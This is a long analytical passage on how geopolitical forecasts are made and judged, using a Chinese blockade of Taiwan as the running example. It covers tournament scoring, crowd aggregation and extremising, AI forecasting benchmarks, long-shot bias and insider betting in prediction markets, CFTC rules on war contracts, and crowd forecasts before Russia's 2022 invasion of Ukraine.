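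*Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) describes the data from roughly the first two years. The 2,365 forecasters all had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. Each received $150 for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and the best 20 were named on a leaderboard. Half of the 166 questions stayed open for 72 days or more. Forecasters could update their answers as often as they liked, but most gave only one forecast per question, and the most anyone gave on a single question was 131.

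Forecasters who kept updating their forecasts scored better, because the tournament averaged Brier scores over all the days a question was open. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, cuts that to 5% halfway through, and the event does not happen. Their average score is 0.021, better than the 0.04 they would have received by staying at 20%. Mellers and colleagues found that frequent updating predicted accuracy better than any other behaviour they measured.

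*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that daily averaging rewards inflated forecasts of sudden events, such as the start of a war. Suppose the question is whether China will blockade Taiwan within 100 days. The first day's forecast makes up 1/50 of the score if a blockade begins on day 50 and closes the question, but only 1/100 if no blockade comes. Because that forecast counts twice as much when the answer is yes, someone who believes the chance is 3% gets the best expected score by reporting 0.03 × 2/(0.03 × 2 + 0.97) = 5.8%. Few volunteers are likely to have worked this out, though.

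### Selection, training and teams

At the end of each year, the Good Judgment Project named its most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together for the next year. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If they had merely been lucky, their scores would have fallen back towards the average. Among all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. The 70% figure slightly overstates how lasting the skill is, because superforecasters also had better teammates in their second year.

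The best superforecaster in the second year, Doug Lorch, had a Brier score of 0.14 on the doubled scale, where random guessing scored 0.53. A forecaster who always gave one outcome a 93% chance, and was right 93% of the time, would score about 0.13. Over the four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

Accurate forecasters tended to be intelligent, to know a lot about politics and to look for evidence against their own views. The project also tried to improve forecasters' accuracy by giving a randomly chosen group about an hour of training in probability. The training taught them to start from base rates, average estimates from different sources and watch for common biases. Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones in all four years. Of the principles that forecasters reported using, only the use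 of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. This gives some support to starting a Taiwan forecast from the historical record.

Discussion helped here too, as in the test of the IDEA protocol. Teams were 23% more accurate than individuals, apparently because members shared information and challenged each other. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) have since questioned the statistics behind the training and team effects, arguing that the analyses did not control for differences in method. Such differences did exist. For example, volunteers picked their own questions, and trained forecasters made more predictions per question than untrained ones, so some of their advantage came from updating.

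Mellers and colleagues also report how much accuracy each group lost when an analyst rounded its forecasts to seven equally wide categories. The scores seem to use a single squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

| Group | Average Brier score | Increase in score after rounding |
|---|---|---|
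| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 10.4% |

Rounding reduced superforecasters' accuracy the most because their fine distinctions were informative. With seven equal steps, every forecast from 0% to 14% becomes 7%, so a reader can't tell a 1% chance of a blockade from a 12% chance. American intelligence agencies also use a seven-step scale, but with steps of unequal width, and rounding to that scale made the superforecasters' score 6.1% worse.

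### Combining many forecasts into one

The simplest way to combine forecasts is to take the median, which a few wild answers can barely move. An alternative is to average the log odds. For forecasts p₁ to pₙ, the average is

L = (1/n) Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

and the combined probability is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Log odds treat the step from 1% to 2% as a large one, since it roughly doubles the odds, and the step from 50% to 51% as a small one.

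Suppose five people estimate the probability of a blockade of Taiwan next year as 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 10%. The median is 3%. The log odds are −4.60, −3.89, −3.48, −3.18 and −2.20. Their average is −3.47, which also converts to 3%. The ordinary average is higher, at 4%, because the 10% pulls it up.

Tournaments can also weight forecasts by the forecaster's record and by how recent they are. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, uses a typical formula:

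p̄ = Σ dᵢwᵢpᵢ / Σ dᵢwᵢ

Here dᵢ is 1 for the most recent 72% of forecasts on a question and 0 for the rest, which removes stale answers. The weight wᵢ is an accuracy score times a score for frequent updating. Both scores run from 0.1 for the worst forecaster to 1 for the best. Suppose all five forecasts above are recent, the person who said 10% scores 1 on both measures, and the other four score 0.5 on both. The first person's weight is then 1 and the others' weights are 0.25 each. The other four forecasts add up to 10%, so the combined forecast rises from 4% to (10% + 0.25 × 10%)/2 = 6.25%.

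The last step is extremising, which pushes the combined forecast away from 50%:

p̂ = p̄^a / (p̄^a + (1 − p̄)^a)

This is the same as multiplying the log odds by a. If a is 1, the forecast stays the same. If a is above 1, the forecast moves towards 0% or 100%, and if a is below 1, it moves towards 50%. The argument for extremising is that each person knows only part of what the group knows. If several people have different pieces of evidence and each forecasts 70%, someone who had all the evidence would usually be more confident.

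The Good Judgment Project averaged forecasters' log odds, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better past accuracy and greater effort. It estimated the factor a from earlier results. Mellers and colleagues report that this method beat the project's other methods in all four years and improved on a control group's simple average by as much as 60%.

### What extremising does to a forecast of 3%

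Most ACE questions had an answer somewhere in the middle of the scale, where extremising is a modest correction. Near zero it is drastic:

| Factor a | A group forecast of 60% becomes | A group forecast of 3% becomes | Ten-year risk if the 3% was for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 58% | 5.8% | 45% |
| 1 (no change) | 60% | 3% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 0.54% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.10% | 1.0% |

Martin uses a factor of 1.5, taken from earlier research. It raises a 60% forecast by five points but divides a 3% forecast by more than five. In the weighted example, it would cut the 6.25% forecast to 1.7%, which more than reverses the effect of giving the best forecaster extra weight.

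The Brier score barely penalises this error. If the true chance is 3%, reporting 0.54% worsens the expected Brier score by only 2%, compared with 20% for the log score. Someone who chose a by minimising Brier scores over hundreds of ordinary questions could pick a value that is badly wrong for rare events without noticing.

The standard formula can also push the pooled forecast in the wrong direction, because it treats 50% as the point of ignorance. Someone who knew nothing else about the Taiwan Strait would estimate the chance of a blockade next year from a base rate, such as the 1.3% a year that Laplace's rule gives for the main island. If five people start there and each moves up to about 3% because of different worrying evidence, pooling the evidence should produce a figure above 3%. An analyst can allow for this by multiplying only the distance from the base rate. In log odds, 1.3% is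 −4.33 and 3% is −3.48, so a factor of 1.5 gives −4.33 + 1.5 × 0.85 = −3.05, or 4.5%. With the same factor, the standard formula gives about 0.54%, roughly an eighth as much. Neither adjustment has much justification if the forecasters all rely on the same news reports.

Readers of a published crowd forecast of a rare event therefore need to know how the site calculates it. RAND's crowd gave a figure of 1% for Taiwan in December 2025. On a site that extremised by 1.5, a displayed 1% would mean that the combined forecast was about 4.5% before the adjustment.

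### Adding statistical models

IARPA followed ACE with the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which tested whether people and statistical models together would beat people alone. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports on the second trial, which ran from April to November 2019 with 398 questions. The researchers recruited 547 people through an online job site and paid them $20 a week for at least five forecasts. Some saw only historical data, and others also saw a model's forecast. A control group of 538 people from the same site used a separate platform with no charts or models.

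The best hybrid method scored 0.3065 on a Brier scale from 0 to 2, about 10% less error than the best control method's 0.3398. Only part of this improvement came from the models. The hybrid method used forecasts from both groups of people, about twice as many as the control method had. Benjamin and colleagues calculated that a better aggregation formula, applied to the control group alone, would have closed 31% of the gap. Adding the second group's forecasts brought this to 97%, and adding the models' own forecasts closed the last 3%. Some people in the second group had seen model forecasts, but this helped only the more skilled among them.

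The better formula extremised less, especially at the start of the season, and even moved early forecasts towards 50%. An extremising factor that suited the volunteers of 2013 may therefore be too strong for another crowd.

The models were of limited use for political questions. Most relied on a series of past values, such as exchange rates or petrol prices. Charts with model forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions. Benjamin and colleagues say that such models are ill-suited to rare or idiosyncratic events.

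Martin tried a different kind of model, the Bayesian network, on 694,442 Good Judgment Project forecasts covering 303 yes-or-no questions. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities showing how each variable depends on those that point to it. Martin's networks predicted outcomes from an individual forecast, its distance from the crowd's forecast, the time left on the question and the forecaster's record. In principle, such a network can learn that a forecaster who disagrees with the crowd is usually wrong, but deserves attention if their past record is good.

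The test measured how often a method gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. The weighted and extremised crowd forecast did this 98.5% of the time, the best network 94% and the best logistic regression, a standard statistical model, 84%. Martin suggests that the networks lost information because they sorted every number into a few categories, and that the crowd forecast already contained most of what the networks could have added. The networks' inputs also included the distance between a forecast and the crowd's forecast but not its direction, so a forecast of 20% and a distance of ten points could mean a crowd forecast of either 10% or 30%.

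The crowd's 98.5% measures how well it ordered its forecasts, not whether its probabilities were right. Extremising keeps forecasts in the same order, so the crowd would have had the same result with a factor of 1 or 3. We therefore can't use this result to decide whether a group forecast of 3% should become 0.5%.

### The comparison with intelligence analysts

The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, although the analysts could read classified information. It first appeared in a November 2013 column by David Ignatius of the *Washington Post*, who attributed it to a participant in the project. Mellers and colleagues repeat the figure but apply it more generally to "intelligent lay people" who use the project's methods.

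The main evidence is a 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme at IARPA, and colleagues. It compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where intelligence agency employees traded with points instead of money on a classified network. On 139 questions from 2013 and 2014, the project's best method had a Brier score about 35% lower than the market's, roughly 0.15 against 0.23. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

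That result is not a comparison of superforecasters with analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirm that the winning method combined ordinary forecasters with superforecasters. They have no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The study also cannot be the source of Ignatius's figure, or at least not all of it, because fewer than 20% of its questions had closed when the column appeared.

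The dispute is over how much of the 35% came from better forecasters and how much from a better formula. In their review, technicalities and colleagues cite two other results from Goldstein's study. The project's prediction market for volunteers was about as accurate as the analysts' market, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The volunteers thus led clearly only when the project combined their forecasts with its weighting and extremising formula. The researchers also chose that formula from about twenty candidates after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

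This is good evidence that the formula mattered a great deal, but other differences between the volunteers and analysts may explain part of the gap. The volunteers received a small payment, and the analysts may have trusted information too much because it was secret. Classified markets also have few traders, which makes their prices less accurate. Collecting probabilities directly from analysts and putting them through the same formula would settle the question, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

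Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler argue indirectly for the superforecasters. In the following year, a market made up only of superforecasters was about as accurate as the project's best formula. If that formula was 35% better than the analysts' market, a superforecaster-only market might have been too. But this argument combines results from two different years and sets of questions.

It is also unclear whether the analysts' market represented expert opinion, because a specialist on the Horn of Africa could trade on the price of the rouble. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market with 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports, which analysts had written in their own fields, and found that the market was more accurate. The reports gave their forecasts in words, so the researchers asked five other analysts to convert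 them into probabilities. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected to that step because the reports' average Brier score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on who converted them, and the reports scored better when the converters were good forecasters themselves.

Technicalities and colleagues conclude from all the studies they found that the case for generalists over experts is weak. Only one study, which is unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts using similar methods, and the forecasters were ahead by about 3%. For Taiwan, this suggests that choosing between superforecasters and China specialists matters less than getting many numerical forecasts from either group and combining them well.

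The agencies made little use of the results. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, one of whom estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the classified market. The reasons interviewees gave most often were bureaucratic politics (60%) and a lack of interest in numerical probabilities (56%).

### Rare and violent events

ACE provides little evidence about forecasting events as unlikely as a blockade of Taiwan, because its organisers mostly avoided them. According to Kokotajlo, they chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which would have excluded a six-month question on Taiwan with an answer near 1%. In Martin's sample, even the less common outcome accounted for about 20% of the forecasts.

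No published account of ACE appears to give the share of questions that concerned rare, violent events, or forecasters' accuracy on those alone. Some questions involved violence, like the one on the South China Sea, but a deadly incident somewhere in a disputed sea within a year is far more likely than a blockade. In the hybrid competition, Benjamin and colleagues found no consistent difference in accuracy between topics or regions, which is mildly reassuring about political questions in general but is not evidence about unlikely ones.

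The organisers had good reason not to fill the tournament with questions about rare events. Forecasts that are too low usually score best on such questions, so the tournament would often have selected the wrong people. It would also have needed a very large number of questions. Extremising can lower a forecast from 3% to 0.54%. Suppose 3% is the right probability for each of 100 unrelated events. There is still a 5% chance that none of them will happen, in which case the 0.54% forecasts will score better. With 20 events, that chance is 54%.

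### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now enter forecasting tournaments, and by late 2026 the best matched top human forecasters on ordinary questions. Many work rather like a Good Judgment team. For example, the system from the start-up Cassi AI splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning and gives a final probability.

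ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, scores AI forecasting systems on events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in their training data. It takes some questions from prediction sites, including Metaculus, Polymarket and RAND's, and generates others from databases, such as share prices and the ACLED records of political violence. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's system was ahead of the superforecasters on questions from prediction sites, which call for more judgement about one-off events.

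The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, considers the problem more serious. Some of the superforecasters quoted in its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one of them would eventually pass the human score by luck.

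For questions from prediction sites, ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, by August 2026, 442 entrants had scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters had not reliably beaten it either. An AI forecast of a blockade that starts from Polymarket's price may therefore contain little information beyond that price, and an analyst who averages the two would be counting the market twice.

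Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Negative scores mean that the professionals did better:

| Season | AI team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
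| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. In the individual rankings, people still took the top four places but held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Selection also matters for AI systems, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both people and AI systems, has about fifty questions, many of them geopolitical. One in spring 2026 was whether the United States would attack Iran. People finished first and second that season, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). On 20 August an AI system led the summer contest, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville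 considers language models close to the best people on political questions, having written a year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville works with Preseen, but readers can check the standings on the public leaderboard.

These results do not appear to include separate scores for low-probability questions. ForecastBench's index comes from the Brier score, so forecasting 0.5% when the right probability is 3% barely worsens a system's score. Researchers could get more rare events by testing AI systems on past wars, but a model's training data may include the outcomes. Even a model with an early training cutoff can find the answer if its search tool returns a misdated article. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, treats such leaks as a serious weakness of tests on past questions.

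AI has made a better test affordable. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. AI systems could forecast thousands of unlikely events around the world, such as coups, border clashes and port closures, and within a year or two researchers would know whether events given a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time.

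Alexander also asks whether AI systems can make good conditional forecasts, which is still unknown. Estimating the risk to computing power depends on such forecasts, for example the chance that Taiwan's chip exports would halve if China imposed a quarantine. Researchers can seldom check these forecasts, so they will have to test the systems on conditions that occur more often, such as a change of government or a rise in interest rates.

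## Prediction markets on war and blockade

A forecasting tournament needs a formula to combine many answers into one probability, while a prediction market uses a price. A Yes contract usually pays one dollar if an event happens by a deadline and nothing otherwise. A No contract pays a dollar if the event does not happen by then, so if a Yes contract costs 5 cents, a No contract costs about 95.

The price acts as a probability because traders profit from correcting it. Suppose Yes costs 50 cents and a trader believes the event has a 60% chance. Each contract is worth 60 cents to them on average, so they should keep buying until the price reaches 60 cents. As Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi point out in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?*, this assumes that the trader has enough money and sees no better bargain elsewhere. The second assumption usually fails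 when the event is unlikely and years away.

### How a 1% chance can trade at 5%

Suppose the true chance of a blockade within a year is 1%, and money earns 4% a year in a savings account. A No contract will be worth 99 cents on average at the end of the year, so a buyer should pay at most 0.99/1.04, or about 95 cents, for it today. If No costs 95 cents and Yes costs 5, even someone who knows the true chance would earn little more by buying No than by leaving the money in savings, so the price of Yes can stay near 5%, five times the true probability.

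The same person would pay at most about 1 cent for Yes. Between 1 and 5 cents, well-informed traders have no reason to trade, so the price depends on gamblers, people who overestimate the danger, and businesses that want insurance.

More generally, if the true probability is q, money earns r a year elsewhere and the contract has T years to run, the highest Yes price that nobody gains by correcting is

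1 − (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T

With r at 4%, this gives:

| True probability | Half a year | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 11% | 18% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 12% | 19% |
| 5% | 6.8% | 8.7% | 16% | 22% |
| 20% | 22% | 23% | 29% | 34% |

A five-year contract on an impossible event could trade at 18 cents. A one-year contract on an event with a 20% chance would be priced only three points too high. In July 2026, Polymarket's contract on an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 traded at 13% with 17 months to run. On these assumptions, that price is consistent with a true chance as low as 8%.

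If the platform pays 4% interest on open positions, the same as a savings account, the buyer of No loses nothing by waiting and would pay up to 99 cents, which brings the ceiling on Yes back to 1%. If the platform paid 2.5% while savings accounts paid 4%, the ceiling would be 2.4%. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, began paying interest on positions in 2024, and Polymarket later did so for some long-dated contracts, so interpreting a price requires checking whether that contract pays interest. Interest helps less if traders have better alternatives. If the platform paid no interest, someone who expects 10% a year from shares would pay only 90 cents for No.

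Fees add to the distortion. With a fee of 1 cent per contract, the first buyer would pay at most about 94 cents for No, down from 95.

Doubts about the payout push the price the other way. Polymarket's traders hold a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and nobody knows whether the peg, the platform or the banks behind them would survive a war between the United States and China. Suppose the true chance of such a war is 5%, but traders expect a winning contract to be worth only 50 cents in today's money once the war has begun. They would then pay at most 2.5 cents for Yes. A company that depends on Taiwanese chips might instead pay 8 cents for the same contract, because it would need the money most during a war. An outsider cannot tell from the price alone which of these motives set it.

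### Thin trading

The probability that a site displays is often the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. If one trader offers 1 cent for Yes and another asks 17, the site may show 9% even though nobody has traded at 9 cents. This matters for little-traded contracts like Polymarket's on a blockade in 2026.

Some markets use an automatic trader that always quotes a price. Strijbis and colleagues used the best-known design, Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. A person who pushes the price of Yes down from p₀ to p₁ pays b × ln(p₀/p₁), and makes a profit of b × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if the event does not happen. The organiser chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. With b at €100, moving the price from 54% to 50% costs €7.70 and can earn €8.34, while moving it from 5% to 1% costs €161 and can earn €4.12. The prices of unlikely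 events therefore tend to stay too high when traders have little cash.

More trading does not always make prediction markets more accurate. An analysis in the American magazine Asterisk (2026) covered 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts that its author, who runs an AI forecasting company, considered potentially useful to the public. Among contracts lasting at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but shorter contracts showed no significant relationship between trading and accuracy. The author suggests that the busiest contracts may attract people looking for entertainment, or that a few people may account for most of the money. The sample included 2,821 contracts on risks such as wars and bank failures, with median trading of $82,000. The author found these contracts good for following known dangers but not for discovering new ones, because a story has to be big before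 it attracts enough traders.

### Accuracy overall and at low prices

Strijbis and colleagues ran a real-money market on 55 geopolitical events in 2023 and the first half of 2024. About 300 people traded in each of three rounds, using €10 from the organisers. One question was whether China would use deadly force against Taiwan, blockade it by sea, do both or do neither by the end of July 2023. The market's Brier score was generally between 0.04 and 0.06, but good scores were easier to achieve because most of the events were unlikely and did not happen. On average, the traders overestimated the chance of an event by around 10%.

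The researchers also compared the market with Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, on about 25 similar questions. The market scored 0.046 and the sites 0.073, where lower is better. But the published forecasts show that the market's lead came from elections, above all Argentina's. On the thirteen questions about wars, nuclear attacks, leaders losing power and similar events, the sites did slightly better, scoring 0.014 against the market's 0.017. These thirteen exclude a question on the American debt ceiling because the paper reports its outcome inconsistently. In January 2023, for example, the market gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear device in Ukraine by the end of July, while Good Judgment Open gave 10% over a longer period.

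None of the thirteen events happened. Even if the market's prices were exactly right and the events were independent, this had about a one-in-five chance of occurring, so the sample cannot show that the prices were too high.

Much larger samples do show a bias. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each subject and time to settlement, Le estimated a slope for adjusting prices to match outcomes. The slope serves as the factor a in the tournaments' extremising formula, so a slope above 1 means that contracts on unlikely events are priced too high and those on likely events too low.

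Averaged over subjects and trade sizes on Kalshi, the slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before settlement to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Politics had the strongest bias. More than a month ahead, its slope was 1.73 on Kalshi but only 1.09 on Polymarket, and the two give very different answers at low prices:

| Price | Adjusted with Kalshi's slope | Adjusted with Polymarket's slope |
|---|---|---|
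| 5 cents | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| 10 cents | 2.2% | 8.4% |
| 20 cents | 8.3% | 18% |
| 70 cents | 81% | 72% |

Neither column is a reliable correction for a Taiwan contract. Le's main analysis leaves out prices below 5 cents and above 95, so the slopes come mostly from events that were far from certain either way. The political category is dominated by elections and government policy, and "more than a month" combines contracts with five weeks left and those with two years left. An analyst who uses a slope should not also subtract the cost of tied-up money, since that cost is probably one reason the slope is above 1.

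Le suggests that the bias also arises because committed partisans on both sides of a political question place large bets that cancel out and keep the price near the middle. On Kalshi, the bias was indeed stronger in large political trades (1.74) than in trades of a single contract (1.19). On Polymarket, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Partisan betting may matter less for a blockade than for an American election.

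*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, covers 188,509 settled Polymarket contracts and nearly 1.9 million daily prices from November 2022 to December 2025. Polymarket's prices had a Brier skill score of 0.398 overall and 0.565 in politics, the highest of any subject. This score normally measures how much a forecaster reduces the Brier score compared with always giving the base rate. The overall calibration slope was 1.112, which would adjust a price of 5 cents to a probability of 3.6%. Long shots were overpriced in every subject, and the bias grew with the time left before settlement.

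Politics came out best in the thesis and worst in Le's study, but the two results are compatible. Prices can do very well at separating events that happen from events that don't, and so earn a high skill score, even if they are all too close to 50%.

The thesis also grouped contracts that depend on the same event, because ten contracts on one war are not ten independent tests. This increased the uncertainty so much that the results for two of the time periods were no longer statistically significant. Any accuracy figure for war contracts would need the same treatment, because there are far fewer wars than contracts about them.

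### Long-shot bets on military action

Bets on military action produce the strangest results. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined all 435,672 Polymarket contracts that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It defined a long-shot bet as at least $2,500 from one account within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices were accurate, no more than 35% of these bets should win.

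| Type of contract | Long-shot bets that won |
|---|---|
| All contracts | 14% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| Military and defence | 51.8% |

Betting the same amount on every military long shot would have made a profit of at least 48%, since each dollar bet on a winner returned at least $2.86.

The timing was also suspicious. In five of the six two-hour periods before military contracts closed, more long-shot bets won than lost. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined the American attack on Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025, which used decoy bombers to mislead observers. Traders placed 19 long-shot bets, worth $164,292, on contracts for an attack by that Saturday, Sunday or Monday, most of them in the hours before the bombs fell. Eight accounts made a combined profit of $1.8 million. Four of them won nearly all their bets on the attack and sold almost nothing before settlement, whereas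 most winning traders took some profit early.

This is strong evidence that some traders knew more than the public, but it does not show that half the winners were insiders. One attack can settle several contracts at once, as this one did, so the bets were not independent. Automated programs also watch for suspicious bets and copy them. In its general analysis of timing, the group counted back from when Polymarket settled a contract, so some winning bets may have followed the first news reports. The group lists luck and ordinary mispricing as other possible explanations.

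Insider trading can make a forecast more accurate. If an official who knows an attack is coming buys Yes shares, the price rises towards 100%, which alerts everyone else. If people in Beijing bet on a blockade they knew about, a shipping company might have a few hours to turn its vessels around. This would not help anyone estimate the supply of AI chips in 2030, because the decision an insider could reveal may not have been made yet. Measuring accuracy by prices from the final hours also credits the crowd with what a few insiders knew.

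Insiders can make prices less accurate long before the event. Suppose an honest trader offers Yes contracts at 10 cents on an attack with a 5% chance. Each sale to an ordinary buyer earns 5 cents on average, but a sale to an insider who knows the attack is coming loses 90 cents. The trader loses money overall if more than one buyer in nineteen is an insider. Sellers will therefore ask for a higher price or leave the market, and either response can keep the price of Yes above the true probability.

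Prediction markets on war also create security risks. A sudden rise in the price could warn the target of an attack, and an official with a large bet would have a reason to influence whether or when the attack took place. Very specific contracts make secrets more valuable. In a sample of 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, Yes cost 10 cents on average when the contract named a single day and 43 cents when it covered more than a week. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet earns a profit of $9,000 on a single-day contract and about $1,300 on a longer one.

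American government employees, including soldiers, may not use confidential government information for private gain, and Polymarket published rules against insider trading in March 2026. Such rules are hard to enforce on Polymarket because users trade through digital wallets without proving who they are, and one person can have several wallets. Kalshi requires government-issued identification.

### American rules on war contracts

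The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates prediction markets in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, federal law lets the CFTC bar contracts that involve war, terrorism or assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The agency's earlier rule prohibited all such contracts, as the Miami Herald reported when the CFTC proposed a replacement in June 2026. In the proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the CFTC argues that prices provide useful information about the probability of events.

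The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026. It no longer bans war contracts automatically, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). But the agency expects to find that contracts settling directly on war are contrary to the public interest in the "overwhelming majority of cases". It will weigh a contract's value for insurance and information against the risks of manipulation, disputed settlement and misuse of confidential information.

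A review must begin within ten days of listing and normally ends by day 90. If the CFTC has issued no order by then, the contract may stay on the market. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, so it cannot apply before February 2027.

A contract on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would probably count as a war contract. The question proposed earlier about lost chip exports might also count, because its judges must decide whether Chinese force caused the loss. A version resolved using trade figures alone would probably fall outside the rule, and companies could still use it to insure themselves against a blockade.

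Another new rule will make insiders easier to trace by requiring exchanges under the CFTC to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Both rules apply to exchanges registered with the CFTC, but Polymarket's main international platform is outside that system. Strict US treatment of war contracts may therefore leave most of this trading on platforms where identities are hardest to check.

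## Two shocks that happened: Ukraine in 2022 and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Russia began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Persian Gulf that carried about a fifth of the world's exports of oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG). Scholars, crowds and traders made dated forecasts about both events, so we can compare how early each group gave warning.

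### Ukraine: forecasts before the invasion

A base rate would have given no warning of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. On a narrow count, Russia attacked two neighbouring states between 1992 and 2021, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. The Jeffreys formula then gives a probability of 2.5/30, or 8% a year, for another such attack. Russia had not tried to conquer a whole country in that period, so the same formula gives 0.5/30, or 1.7% a year, for an attempt to do so.

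Nobody appears to have published a crowd forecast of the invasion a year before it happened. In spring 2021 Russia massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, then pulled many of them back. The earliest recorded forecasts date from that December, after the *Washington Post* reported on the 3rd that American intelligence expected an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. A week later, RAND's forecasting site, then called INFER and now closed, opened the question *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) and cited the American warning.

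The fullest series of forecasts comes from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022). The political writer Richard Hanania recorded Metaculus' forecast on other dates alongside his own. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, adds the figures for 31 January and for Manifold.

| Date | Metaculus: invasion in 2022 | Other forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | – |
| 18 January | 52% | – |
| 31 January | 44% | – |
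| 2 February | 49% | Hanania 65% |
| 12 February | 65% | – |
| 14 February | – | Manifold 36% |
| 16 February | 60% | Hanania 78% |
| 19 February | 75% | Hanania 90% |
| 22 February | 89% | – |

The Metaculus crowd's forecast had reached 35% by 12 December. In log odds, that was more than halfway from the historical base rate of 1.7% to the crowd's last forecast before the war, 89%. Moving from 1.7% to 35% multiplies the odds by about 32, while moving from 35% to 89% multiplies them by 15.

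A company that had decided to act when the forecast passed 50% would have acted by 18 January, then seen the forecast fall below 50% for about two weeks. Manifold's traders did worse, and their forecast barely reached 50% before the invasion. On 14 February their Brier score was 0.41, against 0.12 to 0.16 for the Metaculus forecasts on either side of that date. Alexander advised trusting Metaculus more than Manifold until further notice, although one event is weak evidence.

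The final forecasts that some sites display are useless for judging foresight. RAND's crowd finished at 89%, but the question did not settle until 28 February, four days into the war. Good Judgment Open shows a final forecast of 100% for the correct answer to *Between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022, will NATO* (2021).

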